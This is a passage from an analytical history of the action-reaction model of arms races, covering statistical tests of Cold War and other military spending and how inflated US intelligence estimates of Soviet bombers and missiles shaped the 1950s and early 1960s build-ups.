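In the stable cases, a temporary error has only temporary effects. Once A counts correctly, both countries drift back to 20. Real arsenals are unlikely to shrink so easily, because missiles come with silos, crews, factories and supporters in Congress. The equations treat disarming as no harder than arming, so they probably understate how long the effects of a false alarm can last.

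### McNamara and Rathjens

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the action-reaction model famous as a claim about nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reprints the main passages of his speech to editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that a nuclear build-up by either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever their intentions. He applied this to "realistically potential actions" as well as actual ones, and to defensive weapons as well as offensive ones.

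McNamara's main example was an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, meant to destroy incoming warheads. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy American system would give the Soviets a strong motive to build enough extra offensive weapons to cancel it out. He then announced a lighter system to defend against China. According to a State Department history, he had privately told President Johnson that deployment was wrong, although he thought Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system.

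McNamara (1967), in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, also endorsed a planning rule that feeds the action-reaction process he described. He said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case" about an attacker's capabilities and intentions. In December 1962 he had told President Kennedy that the right policy was to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". In the worked example, if A counts B's arms correctly but buys twice what it thinks it needs, A settles at 60 and B at 40, which is twice B's previous level, even though neither side has overestimated anything. If both sides follow the rule, there is no stable level.

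George Rathjens of MIT, who had served on defence science panels, developed the argument in "The Dynamics of the Arms Race" (*Scientific American*, April 1969). He thought recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. He blamed uncertainty, and wrote that the race could not be curbed unless each side knew more about the other's intentions and capabilities. More information would help if planners assume large numbers when they are unsure, but it would help less if they would buy double even with good information.

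Including expected programmes made the theory more realistic, since a country that waits to see a missile deployed may respond years too late. But it also made the theory much harder to refute, because a reaction can now come before the action or respond to one that never happens. Almost any weapon can count as a reply to something the other side might have built. Wohlstetter (1974), who held that Americans had mostly underestimated future Soviet offensive forces, called the idea a "portentous tautology".

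### Tests on American and Soviet spending

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the equations, but budgets that grow by a fixed percentage for purely domestic reasons follow the same curve. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera later found that a model of bureaucratic habit, in which each budget is last year's plus a small increase, fitted Richardson's data as well as an arms-race model did.

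The best-known negative result for the superpowers is Kugler, Organski and Fox's *Deterrence and the Arms Race* (1980). They regressed American and Soviet spending on offensive strategic nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1976 on each country's own previous spending and its rival's. Richardson's model predicts a positive coefficient on the rival's spending, but both coefficients were negative. An extra dollar of Soviet spending went with about 35 cents less American spending, and an extra American dollar with about 6 cents less Soviet spending a year later. The Soviet response is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the American one barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for significance. Lags of two to five years fitted worse. Each country's own past spending explained most of the pattern in its spending, and they concluded that there was no arms race.

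That conclusion is too strong. Twenty-five annual figures are weak evidence about two series that mostly moved in opposite directions, because America built its force early and the Soviet Union built later. Kugler and colleagues admit that the United States may have felt safe enough to wait until its early lead had gone. They also left out ABM systems because these were never widely deployed, but McNamara's central claim was that one side's defences would provoke the other to build more offensive weapons.

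Other tests have produced conflicting results. Kugler and colleagues describe a 1973 study by John Lambert that found action and reaction in strategic weapons, strongest over two years. They also describe a 1977 study by Charles Ostrom in which neither an arms-race model nor a budgetary one did better than a random model on total defence spending from 1954 to 1975. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, tested whether each country's past spending helped to predict the other's in twelve pairs commonly described as racing. In most pairs it didn't, and in the rest Richardson's particular equations did not fit.

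The test most relevant to self-fulfilling beliefs is Ostrom and Marra's *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate* (1986), because it used U.S. estimates of Soviet spending. Their model of American budget-making also included public opinion. They found that the United States reacted to the estimates, and that this reaction produced a very substantial part of the growth in American military spending after 1978. This is evidence for the second link, the response at home, but it does not show whether the estimates were too high or whether the Soviet Union responded in turn.

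McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, suggest why other tests might miss a reaction. They modelled military spending, diplomatic hostility and American national output together, and found a pattern consistent with each superpower forming rational expectations about the other. If governments anticipate each other, much of the reaction will happen at the same time as the action, and tests that look for delayed replies will miss that part.

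### India, Pakistan and the wider record

India and Pakistan provide the best statistical support for Richardson. Smith reports that their military spending, in constant dollars, fitted a fairly stable action-reaction process from 1962 to 1997, but that the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) also reports a long-run link called cointegration, in which two series wander but do not drift apart. Even this case is disputed, since the political scientist Ido Oren found in 1994 that the apparent race disappeared in a model based on how hostile the two countries were to each other. Crises may have driven both budgets.

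Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) found in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* that Greek and Turkish military spending was linked, but not in the way Richardson's equations require.

In *Determining Military Expenditures* (2009), Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith analysed a larger sample of 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, allowing for national income, population, war and democracy. Rivals' spending had a small and statistically insignificant effect on a country's own military spending. But when they left out most NATO and Warsaw Pact members and included the total spending of all the countries that affected a state's security, friendly or not, that total had a clear positive effect. They suggest that governments may want to keep up with their neighbours' latest equipment whether or not they feel threatened. If so, arms can spread between countries even when there is little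 fear.

Dunne and Smith (2007) reviewed the field in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and concluded that the strength of a country's reaction is unlikely to stay constant over time. They also concluded that studying two countries in isolation can mislead, because each also watches others. Large samples of countries can still give a useful average reaction. For a particular rivalry, however, Smith later concluded that there is little evidence of stable equations linking the two sides' spending or capabilities.

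### Why the tests are weak

Military budgets change slowly, so last year's budget predicts this year's very well, and adding the rival's spending improves the prediction little. Two budgets can also rise together because both economies are growing, both countries fear a third, or a new technology has become available to both. A positive coefficient on the rival's spending may therefore reflect a shared trend, while a negative one may mean only that the two countries built up their forces at different times.

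Delayed reactions also make the equations hard to test. Kugler and colleagues allowed five years for a reaction and thought this generous, but a new strategic weapon can take ten years or more to develop. A 25-year series contains only two or three such cycles. Theorists have long been able to include a delay in the equations, and *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) shows when such a system settles down. But a researcher still has to choose the delay, and can try several until one fits the data.

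Spending is also a poor measure of what frightens a rival. Two countries may get very different forces for the same money, and comparisons depend on exchange rates. The Soviet figures in Kugler's study were American estimates of what Soviet weapons would have cost to build in the United States. Kugler and colleagues reply that American leaders saw those same estimates. That is a fair defence for studying American reactions, but a weaker one for Soviet reactions, because Soviet planners knew their own spending and were reacting to their own view of America.

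Each test of Richardson's equations also depends on a choice of data, delay and statistical method, so when a test fails, the fault could lie in the equations or in any of those choices. Smith adds that the freedom to make these choices allows researchers to keep searching until they confirm what they already believed. The mixed results therefore count against a simple, constant reaction to spending, but they are only weak evidence against an occasional reaction to a particular weapon or scare.

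### The case that the Soviets built for their own reasons

Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, argued that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have answered the other's moves as the theory required. The Soviet economy ran on five-year plans, and its leaders wanted steady work for their weapons designers and factories. Because weapons took a long time to develop, a planner had to counter a weapon that might change or be dropped. In the early 1980s, Soviet planners could not design a reply to America's new MX missile because the Americans had not decided how to base it.

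Domestic bargaining shaped the details on the American side. Gray's example is the plan for 200 MX missiles, a number the Air Force negotiated with a senator who did not want a force large enough to threaten a first strike. Gray thought the United States increased its defence effort sharply after shocks such as the Korean War and the missile gap and then eased off, while Soviet defence spending grew by roughly 4 per cent a year.

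Gray expected the Soviets to respond to a large change in total American effort and to adjust their tactics to particular weapons, but not to answer each major programme with one of their own. He also admitted there was almost no direct evidence of Soviet motives, so both he and his opponents were inferring motives from the weapons. Soviet decision records have since made better evidence possible.

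In one of Gray's examples, the CIA reportedly forecast in 1980 that the Soviets might answer the MX with well over 20,000 ICBM warheads. Gray says the agency reached this forecast mostly by strategic logic, without Soviet evidence. Believers in the action-reaction theory can therefore inflate a threat too, by assuming a response that the rival has not planned.

The National Institute for Public Policy, which published Gray's paper, later published *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021). Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne wrote it to rebut critics of American nuclear modernisation and missile defence, with funding from the Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife foundations. They relied partly on interviews with former American officials, who know more about why America built its weapons than about why the Soviet Union built its own.

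Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries' programmes influenced each other, but object to the idea that America led and others followed. According to NIPP, a speaker at an institute event that year went further and described American initiatives since the 1960s as reactions to opponents. That amounts to keeping one of Richardson's response terms and setting the other to zero, so in the worked example B would stay at 10 whatever A did. If A saw B as 50 per cent larger than it was, A would settle at 17.5 instead of 15, which would waste money but not make its fear come true.

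Many of the interviewees cited Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told a House committee in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The line carries weight because Brown supported arms control. But it describes the direction of Soviet spending, not its speed, and Richardson's equations can produce this pattern when one side is behind. Suppose A has 30 units and B has 10. B is then adding arms at a rate of 15. If A cuts its force to 25, B keeps building, but at a rate of 12.5. An observer would see B build before and after the cut and might miss that it had slowed.

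### Was restraint ever returned?

Trachtenberg and colleagues say they found no evidence that rivals would have reciprocated American restraint. Franklin Miller, a former official they interviewed, gave the example of MIRVs, missile payloads with several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. The United States removed them from its ICBMs, and the Russians did not follow.

The spending record gives the claim some support. Kugler and colleagues estimate that the United States spent 1.7 per cent of its national output on offensive strategic weapons in 1956–60 and 0.4 per cent in 1971–75. The Soviet share was 2.1 per cent in 1956–60, peaked at 3.1 per cent in 1961–65 and was 2.5 per cent in 1971–75. The decline after the peak is poor evidence of Soviet restraint, because a falling share of a growing economy can buy more weapons each year.

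Whether America was holding back is less clear. In 1967 it already had 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers, 656 submarine missile launchers and about 600 long-range bombers. Around 1980 it could deliver about 8,300 warheads, compared with 4,000 for the Soviet Union. A Soviet planner could reasonably have concluded that America had finished a build-up rather than renounced one. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) also notes that recent scholars see American policy in the arms talks of the 1970s as far more competitive than earlier accounts suggested.

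Missile defence is a better test, because both governments accepted limits in the ABM Treaty of 1972. Gray attributes Soviet agreement to self-interest, since Soviet technology was close to a decade behind. He may well be right, but self-interested restraint can still be mutual. His stronger point is that the Soviets went on to build offensive forces well suited to defeating the American defences that the treaty had stopped. This counts against McNamara's prediction, unless the Soviets had designed those forces earlier, in expectation of the defences. Gray's own ten-year lead times make that possible.

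The Soviet Union reciprocated American restraint at least once. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty. Eight days later the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts, though American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept the promise. The Cold War was ending and the Soviet economy was collapsing, so the exchange is weak evidence of how the Soviet Union would have responded to similar restraint in 1967.

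## American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, 1955 to 1961

The declassified estimates show what American officials thought they were arming against, which budgets do not. Those from 1955 to 1961 contain two false alarms, first about Soviet bombers and then about Soviet missiles.

### Bombers over Moscow

On 13 July 1955, at the yearly Soviet air display, American attachés in Moscow saw ten Bison bombers fly past, then nine, then another nine. The Bison was a new four-engined jet that seemed nearly equal to the American B-52. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had shown. CIA historians later concluded that the Soviets had apparently sent the same ten aircraft round again in different formations. In an account that Bird and Bird reprint, Fred Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.

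By 1956 the agencies were predicting that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons. The air show made these numbers believable, but analysts derived them from the Fili factory in Moscow, where the Soviets built the Bison:

1. They worked out the factory's floor space from German reconnaissance photographs of the Second World War, and attachés watched for new buildings.
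2. They assumed that the Soviets used this space as efficiently as possible, with two shifts of workers.
3. They applied the "learning curve" of American aircraft companies, whose workers built faster as they gained experience.
4. They assumed that a second factory would open once Fili reached its peak.

The calculation made sense only if the Soviets wanted as many bombers as they could build. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 to destroy the most important targets in the United States, which agreed with the forecast and made it look sounder than it was. The estimators knew they were partly guessing. In a March 1956 estimate reprinted in the CIA history, they wrote that current evidence was incomplete, so they also had to judge what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead.

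CIA economists under Edward Proctor used photographs of tail numbers to show that the forecast was too high. The Air Force had assumed that the Fili factory made Bisons in batches of ten. Proctor's analysts saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, which suggested batches of five. Other markings showed when each aircraft was built. Number 31 came about as long after 24 as 24 came after 22, so the factory probably had not had time to build numbers 25 to 29. The Soviets were therefore making about half as many Bisons as the Air Force thought.

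If half of all Bisons had carried the missing numbers, the chance that ten random sightings would include none of them would have been less than one in a thousand. The Air Force's objection that the sample was too small therefore holds only if the Soviets somehow kept those aircraft from being photographed.

Photographs from the new U-2 spy plane supported the same conclusion. According to Cande Museum's *Metz, France*, the flights of July 1956 found no Bisons at any of nine long-range bomber bases, which allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52s. If so, better intelligence prevented at least some of the arms buildup that the false alarm encouraged.

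The official figures fell more slowly. When the CIA's estimators considered a revision in 1957, they accepted most of the new evidence but treated the observed deliveries as a minimum. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* also mentions inconclusive signs that Bison production was "at last increasing". *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, who worked in the White House, compares the 1957 and 1958 estimates. The agencies had cut their forecast of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1959 from 250–450 to 100–150. By early 1960 they thought the Soviets had about 120 heavy bombers in operational units.

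### Missiles take the bombers' place

The forecast of a large Soviet bomber force collapsed just as missiles became the main worry. Kaplan argues that Sputnik allowed the agencies to drop it without admitting they had misjudged Soviet aims. In his account, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

The December 1957 estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, gives him some support. The agencies "arbitrarily defined" a substantial capability as 500 ICBMs, without inferring the number from anything they had seen in the Soviet Union, and then worked out how soon the Soviets could have that many.

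Analysts also had a sensible reason to expect missiles, because the Soviets were losing interest in heavy bombers and had decided by the late 1950s to concentrate on ICBMs. But analysts treated the shortage of bombers as a sign of missiles to come, when it should also have made them doubt the method they had used to predict the bombers. President Eisenhower drew that lesson when critics began to talk of a missile gap in 1958. He had an aide find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him more willing to resist the new alarm.

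The agencies now expected the first ten Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) shows they had previously expected them in 1960 or 1961. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 about two or at most three years after the first ten. That put the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962, though a later CIA review gave the range as mid-1960 to mid-1961.

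American intelligence had detected only four launches from Tyuratam, the new Soviet test range in Kazakhstan, and two of those had put the Sputniks into orbit. David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, reports that the United States had no system for detecting or tracking launches from Tyuratam at the time. It learned of the first ICBM test from a Soviet announcement and of the second from Khrushchev's remark to a French politician. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought both had mainly been satellite tests, and that the real ICBM flight-test programme had not begun.

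The agencies wrote that the Soviets could probably achieve 500 missiles. In the same conclusions, they wrote that the Soviets would seek a substantial ICBM force "as rapidly as possible". Together, the two statements implied a forecast of 500 missiles.

### The estimate of February 1960

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, far fewer than expected. Thomas Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas ICBM. In his company's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so he reasoned that six tests could not lead to 100 deployed missiles within a year or two. His reasoning was good, but he concluded that the CIA had missed some tests instead of doubting the forecast of 100 missiles. He took his case to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary, and that August the two presented it to Allen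 Dulles, the CIA director. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none.

In August 1959 Dulles consulted a panel of outside missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA internal history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that the panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet missile tests by then, but there had been 25. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets could have as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

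The agencies issued their next main estimate, NIE 11-8-59, on 9 February 1960. The text, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), explains how analysts reached the well-known range of 140 to 200 missiles. They assumed that one large assembly plant was already working and would reach a peak of 15 ICBMs a month, while builders completed up to nine launchers a month. These assumptions gave 140 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, or 200 with a second plant. The analysts made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they acknowledged that such delays were usual.

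American estimators also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. For mid-1961, they put the number at 225 if the missiles performed as well as the evidence allowed, and 470 if they performed as badly as it allowed. The forecast therefore combined how many missiles the Soviets might be able to make with how many the Americans thought they would want.

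Parkinson and Potter set the forecasts beside the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Date | Most agencies | Air Force | Actual launchers | Most agencies' estimate as a multiple of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | About 9 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35–50 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7–9 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4–5 |

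The majority's forecasts were too high by at least 136 launchers for mid-1961 and by at least 259 for mid-1963. Although this gap grew, the ratio of forecast to actual launchers fell, because the Soviets eventually started to deploy missiles in numbers.

The Army and Navy thought the low end of the 140–200 range more likely, while the State Department, the Air Force and the Joint Staff preferred the high end. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range, but it formally dissented over what the Soviets wanted. Most agencies thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack, or to strike first if they believed one was coming. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought they wanted "decisive military superiority", which would allow them to dictate terms or to destroy the United States as a world power with acceptable losses of their own. Different assumptions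 about Soviet motives, rather than different evidence, explain most of the gap of 190 or more launchers between the estimates for mid-1963.

### A new yardstick

While the estimate was still in draft, Dulles had to defend it to the Senate. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had testified that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, denied that there was a gap. A week later Lyndon Johnson opened the joint hearing, which he chaired, by saying that senators meant to find out why the standard had changed from Soviet capabilities to Soviet intentions.

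Dulles argued that the evidence had also improved, pointing out that 15 of the 21 successful long-range ICBM tests had taken place in 1959. He described the programme as orderly. The committees' special counsel, Edwin Weisl, cross-examined him until after half past five. Senator Henry Jackson also doubted Dulles's view that Khrushchev hoped to win without a war.

The senators' suspicion was understandable. None of them knew about the U-2, and Dulles could not tell them. Symington and most of the Democrats who followed him had heard only Air Force figures. They saw an administration under attack for weakness change its estimating method in an election year and arrive at a less alarming estimate.

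The change had not gone far enough. The analysts now asked what the Soviets intended, but they had little direct evidence of intentions, so they relied on factory capacity and American ideas of what a sensible Soviet planner would want. Some officials also still defended the old approach of estimating what the Soviets could have. In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked the agencies to state the largest force the Soviets could have as well as the probable one.

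### Why the estimates were so high

American intelligence could follow Soviet missile tests much better than missile production. By 1960 analysts could detect nearly every successful long-range launch and work out much about the missile's range, engines and warhead. But in an estimate from early that year, which the State Department has published, they admitted that they could not tell from test flights exactly when the first missiles would be ready for use. They also could not learn from tests how many missiles the Soviets had ordered. They had inferred from the tests that the Soviets would widely deploy the SS-6, their first ICBM. But the SS-6, though an excellent space rocket, was a poor weapon because it was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities, and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long.

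Analysts also found no launch sites outside the test range and were unsure what this meant. U-2 flights had covered only part of the country, so the sites could be somewhere else. The better the search, the more finding nothing should lower analysts' confidence that the sites exist. Suppose analysts think it 80 per cent likely that the Soviets are building a large force rather than a small one, and assume the search would always miss a small force. If it would miss a large force 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower their confidence in a large force only to about 78 per cent. If it would miss a large force 30 per cent of the time, their confidence should fall to about 55 per cent, and if only 5 per cent of the time, to about 17 per cent.

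A large missile programme would probably have been hard to hide. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that the Soviets would need up to 500,000 construction workers to build 500 operational missiles on the forecast schedule. In spring 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected sites, many from a list that the Air Force had been slow to share. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, rated no site "probable", and left four as "possible".

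The Army saw what this implied. In the August 1960 estimate, which the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces, its intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The other agencies instead relied partly on Soviet strategic ideas and production habits. They could not agree on a forecast, so they printed three:

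| Programme | Launchers by mid-1963 | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Director of Central Intelligence |
| B | 700 | Air Force |
| C | 200 | Army and Navy |

The State Department, the Joint Staff and a Pentagon representative chose a figure between programmes A and B. Even the lowest programme was more than twice the actual number, which was 91. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes.

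Each service's estimates suited its budget interests, since the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, went further than the rest of the Air Force and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Other agencies dismissed the Army and Navy's low figures as self-interested. The Navy's figures were even easier to dismiss because its intelligence office had long been sceptical about Soviet atomic weapons.

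Budget interests cannot explain the whole error, however. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its preferred figure for mid-1963 was still more than four times too high. Self-interest probably affected how much each agency overestimated, but all of them started from the same mistake about the SS-6.

Secrecy made the problem worse by hiding the disagreement from people who relied on the numbers. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the yearly estimates to contractors, including RAND, the Air Force's research institute. Kaplan reports that RAND's strategists then saw only Air Force figures and did not know other agencies had lower estimates. They tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought they were being cautious.

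American analysts were ready to believe Khrushchev's boasts, partly because earlier Soviet claims had proved true. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM in 1957, as it announced, and anyone could see the Sputniks. In December 1957 the agencies reasoned that such statements had generally rested on real performance or an assured capability. When Khrushchev announced mass production in February 1959, Inlow and Proctor accepted the claim as fact, even though Inlow's branch had found little new evidence of ICBM development that winter. The bluff worked because it matched what analysts already expected. It also gave the Air Force a way to explain photographs that showed no missiles, since a government that exaggerated its missiles in public might also be hiding them.

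### How the correction came

The U-2 gave the agencies their first clear view of the Soviet test ranges, but they still could not tell how many missiles the Soviets had deployed elsewhere. Eisenhower strictly limited the flights because they violated Soviet territory, and he stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers set out to photograph several sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where analysts suspected missile bases. Soviet forces shot him down, and flights over the Soviet Union ended. Parkinson and Potter think his pictures would have shown launch facilities at both sites and raised doubts about the basis of the estimates.

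Satellites replaced the U-2 flights within months. The Corona programme's first successful camera mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp but covered far more ground. Analysts could now look at most of the places where missiles might be, so they could show that missiles were absent. In December, a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time, at Plesetsk. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs, and many of the suspected sites had turned out to be empty.

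In October 1960 a new type of Soviet ICBM exploded at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow said he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed unusually heavy air traffic to the test range and pieced together what had happened as reports from spies arrived. Tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had two new ICBMs, the SS-7 and SS-8. The SS-7 was smaller than the SS-6 and used a fuel that crews could store in the missile, so the Soviets had good reason to wait for it rather than build many SS-6s.

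Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy provided an insider's account of Soviet policy, which photographs could not. In May 1961 he reported that the missile gap was a hoax, but he also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because its whole economy served the state. Despite his report, most of the agencies still estimated in June that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for mid-1961, and the Air Force estimated at least 120. The Army and Navy correctly estimated only "a few".

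In the summer of 1961 satellite photographs identified two ICBM complexes, and on 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that they also worked out why there were so few. They thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles, the SS-6, and to hurry the next generation. After correcting their assumption about Soviet plans, the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The Air Force still expected a large SS-6 deployment and forecast about 250.

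The same September estimate also corrected an earlier underestimate. In February 1960 the agencies had forecast that by mid-1961 the Soviets would have 250 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, which threatened Europe and Asia. The new evidence supported 250 to 300. The agencies had expected that force to stop growing at 250, but now expected 350 to 450 launchers by 1962 or 1963, including some for a new, longer-range missile. They admitted that Soviet planners apparently wanted more of these weapons than they had supposed. American analysts had greatly overestimated the number of missiles that could reach the United States, but their forecast of the shorter-range missiles for 1961 was about right.

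### The CIA's verdict on itself

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the Soviet estimates in the 1950s, reviewed the missile gap for the CIA's leadership. In his paper, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), he admitted that the agencies "grossly overestimated" Soviet ICBM prospects. But he concluded that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He blamed the shock of Soviet missile and space successes from the summer of 1957, and public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. He pointed out that the agencies neither made such comparisons nor published their estimates.

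Stoertz was right about how the crisis began, because Sputnik had alarmed Americans two months before the agencies produced their most extreme forecast. His defence is weaker for the years that followed. Anyone comparing American and Soviet forces needed a figure for the Soviet side, and those figures came from the estimates, through testimony and leaks. Stoertz himself conceded that both critics and defenders of the administration used the estimates' conclusions in public. He also had an interest in the answer, because he had worked on the estimates.

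Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in an unissued CIA briefing note of February 1961 that his office would have preferred to make no numerical estimate because the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary. But the ICBM was the one threat that the United States could not counter, and defence planners needed a figure. If Kent's office had refused to provide one, the planners would probably have used the Air Force's.

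## Whether the missile gap caused the build-ups that followed

In January 1961, when American intelligence still greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force, the United States planned to have 540 Minutemen, ICBMs kept ready to fire in protected underground silos. In September, as most intelligence agencies were correcting the error, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended 1,000. The largest increase came as the estimate collapsed, which makes it harder to argue that the false estimate caused the American build-up.

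### Eisenhower's additions and Kennedy's campaign

The Gaither panel, a group of outside experts, made an early call for a large response. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians. The panel reported on 7 November 1957, a month after Sputnik, and its findings soon reached the newspapers. Fred Kaplan, speaking at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, recalled that the panel warned of a "year of maximum danger", which he thought was 1961, when a Soviet surprise attack might leave the United States unable to retaliate in strength. Paul Nitze, a former head of the State Department's planning staff, helped draft the report, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

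The panel finished a month before the agencies issued their forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, so that forecast can't have prompted its report.

Eisenhower left office with fairly modest missile goals. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a State Department guide to the records, lists them as 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines, which carried 16 missiles each.

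John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in his 1958 Senate race and again when he ran for president. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. He sometimes avoided exact numbers and argued from uncertainty, saying that if the country had to err, "I want us to err on the side of security." The Arms Control Association notes in his defence that the agencies had given him figures they later cut. But he also preferred the Air Force's numbers to the lower ones administration officials gave him.

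### More missiles after the gap disappeared

McNamara took office on 20 January 1961 and made the missile gap his first order of business. He recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, took three or four weeks to find that the gap was in America's favour. He told a group of reporters at a meeting he thought was off the record. The news was in that evening's paper, and some Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be rerun.

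McNamara remembered the United States having about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 300. Few of either were on missiles, so his finding rested mainly on America's huge lead in bombers. The agencies did not circulate firm figures for Soviet missiles until June and September.

The newspaper reports date from about 7 February. On 20 February McNamara recommended adding about $2 billion to the defence budget, including $1,088 million for strategic forces and continental air defence, according to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. He had already decided to bring forward five Polaris submarines by ten months. He also proposed doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, so that he could order more later.

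The best evidence that the missile gap affected American programmes is that Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, expanded the missile programme within weeks of taking office, before his administration had reliable numbers. Nitze, who had helped to write the Gaither report, led the transition team that advised Kennedy on defence. The team wanted a secure retaliatory force plus "some admixture of possible 'win' capabilities".

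But McNamara would have had good reason to want Polaris whatever the estimate. He favoured it because the Soviets could not find and destroy submarines at sea, and that was an advantage whether they had four missiles or 200.

### How McNamara arrived at 1,000

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed in September 1961 that the United States have 900 Minutemen in silos and 100 on railway cars by mid-1967, along with 656 Polaris missiles. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen. Its chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, also asked in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* for early spending on parts that were slow to make, so that the higher totals would remain possible.

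McNamara planned 600 Minutemen for mid-1964, only 60 more than Eisenhower had planned for the same time. McNamara's goal of 1,000 was for a later date, so subtracting Eisenhower's 540 from it doesn't show how many missiles the missile gap added. Most of the 460 difference came from continuing to build after 1964, and nobody knows when Eisenhower or a less alarmed successor would have stopped.

By this time McNamara estimated that the Soviets had 25 to 50 operational launchers, and he described their build-up as deliberate, "not a crash program". He expected them to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, while the Air Force expected about 850. The actual number was near the low end of his range, so his plan was not based on the earlier overestimate behind the missile gap.

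The target list for 1967 rested on guesses about the future. It included between 400 and 1,100 hardened Soviet ICBM sites, although McNamara admitted that there was no evidence yet that the Soviets were hardening any. He also saw that the forecast was partly circular. He wrote that Soviet leaders might not yet have decided how many missiles to build, and that their decisions "will be influenced by our own decisions".

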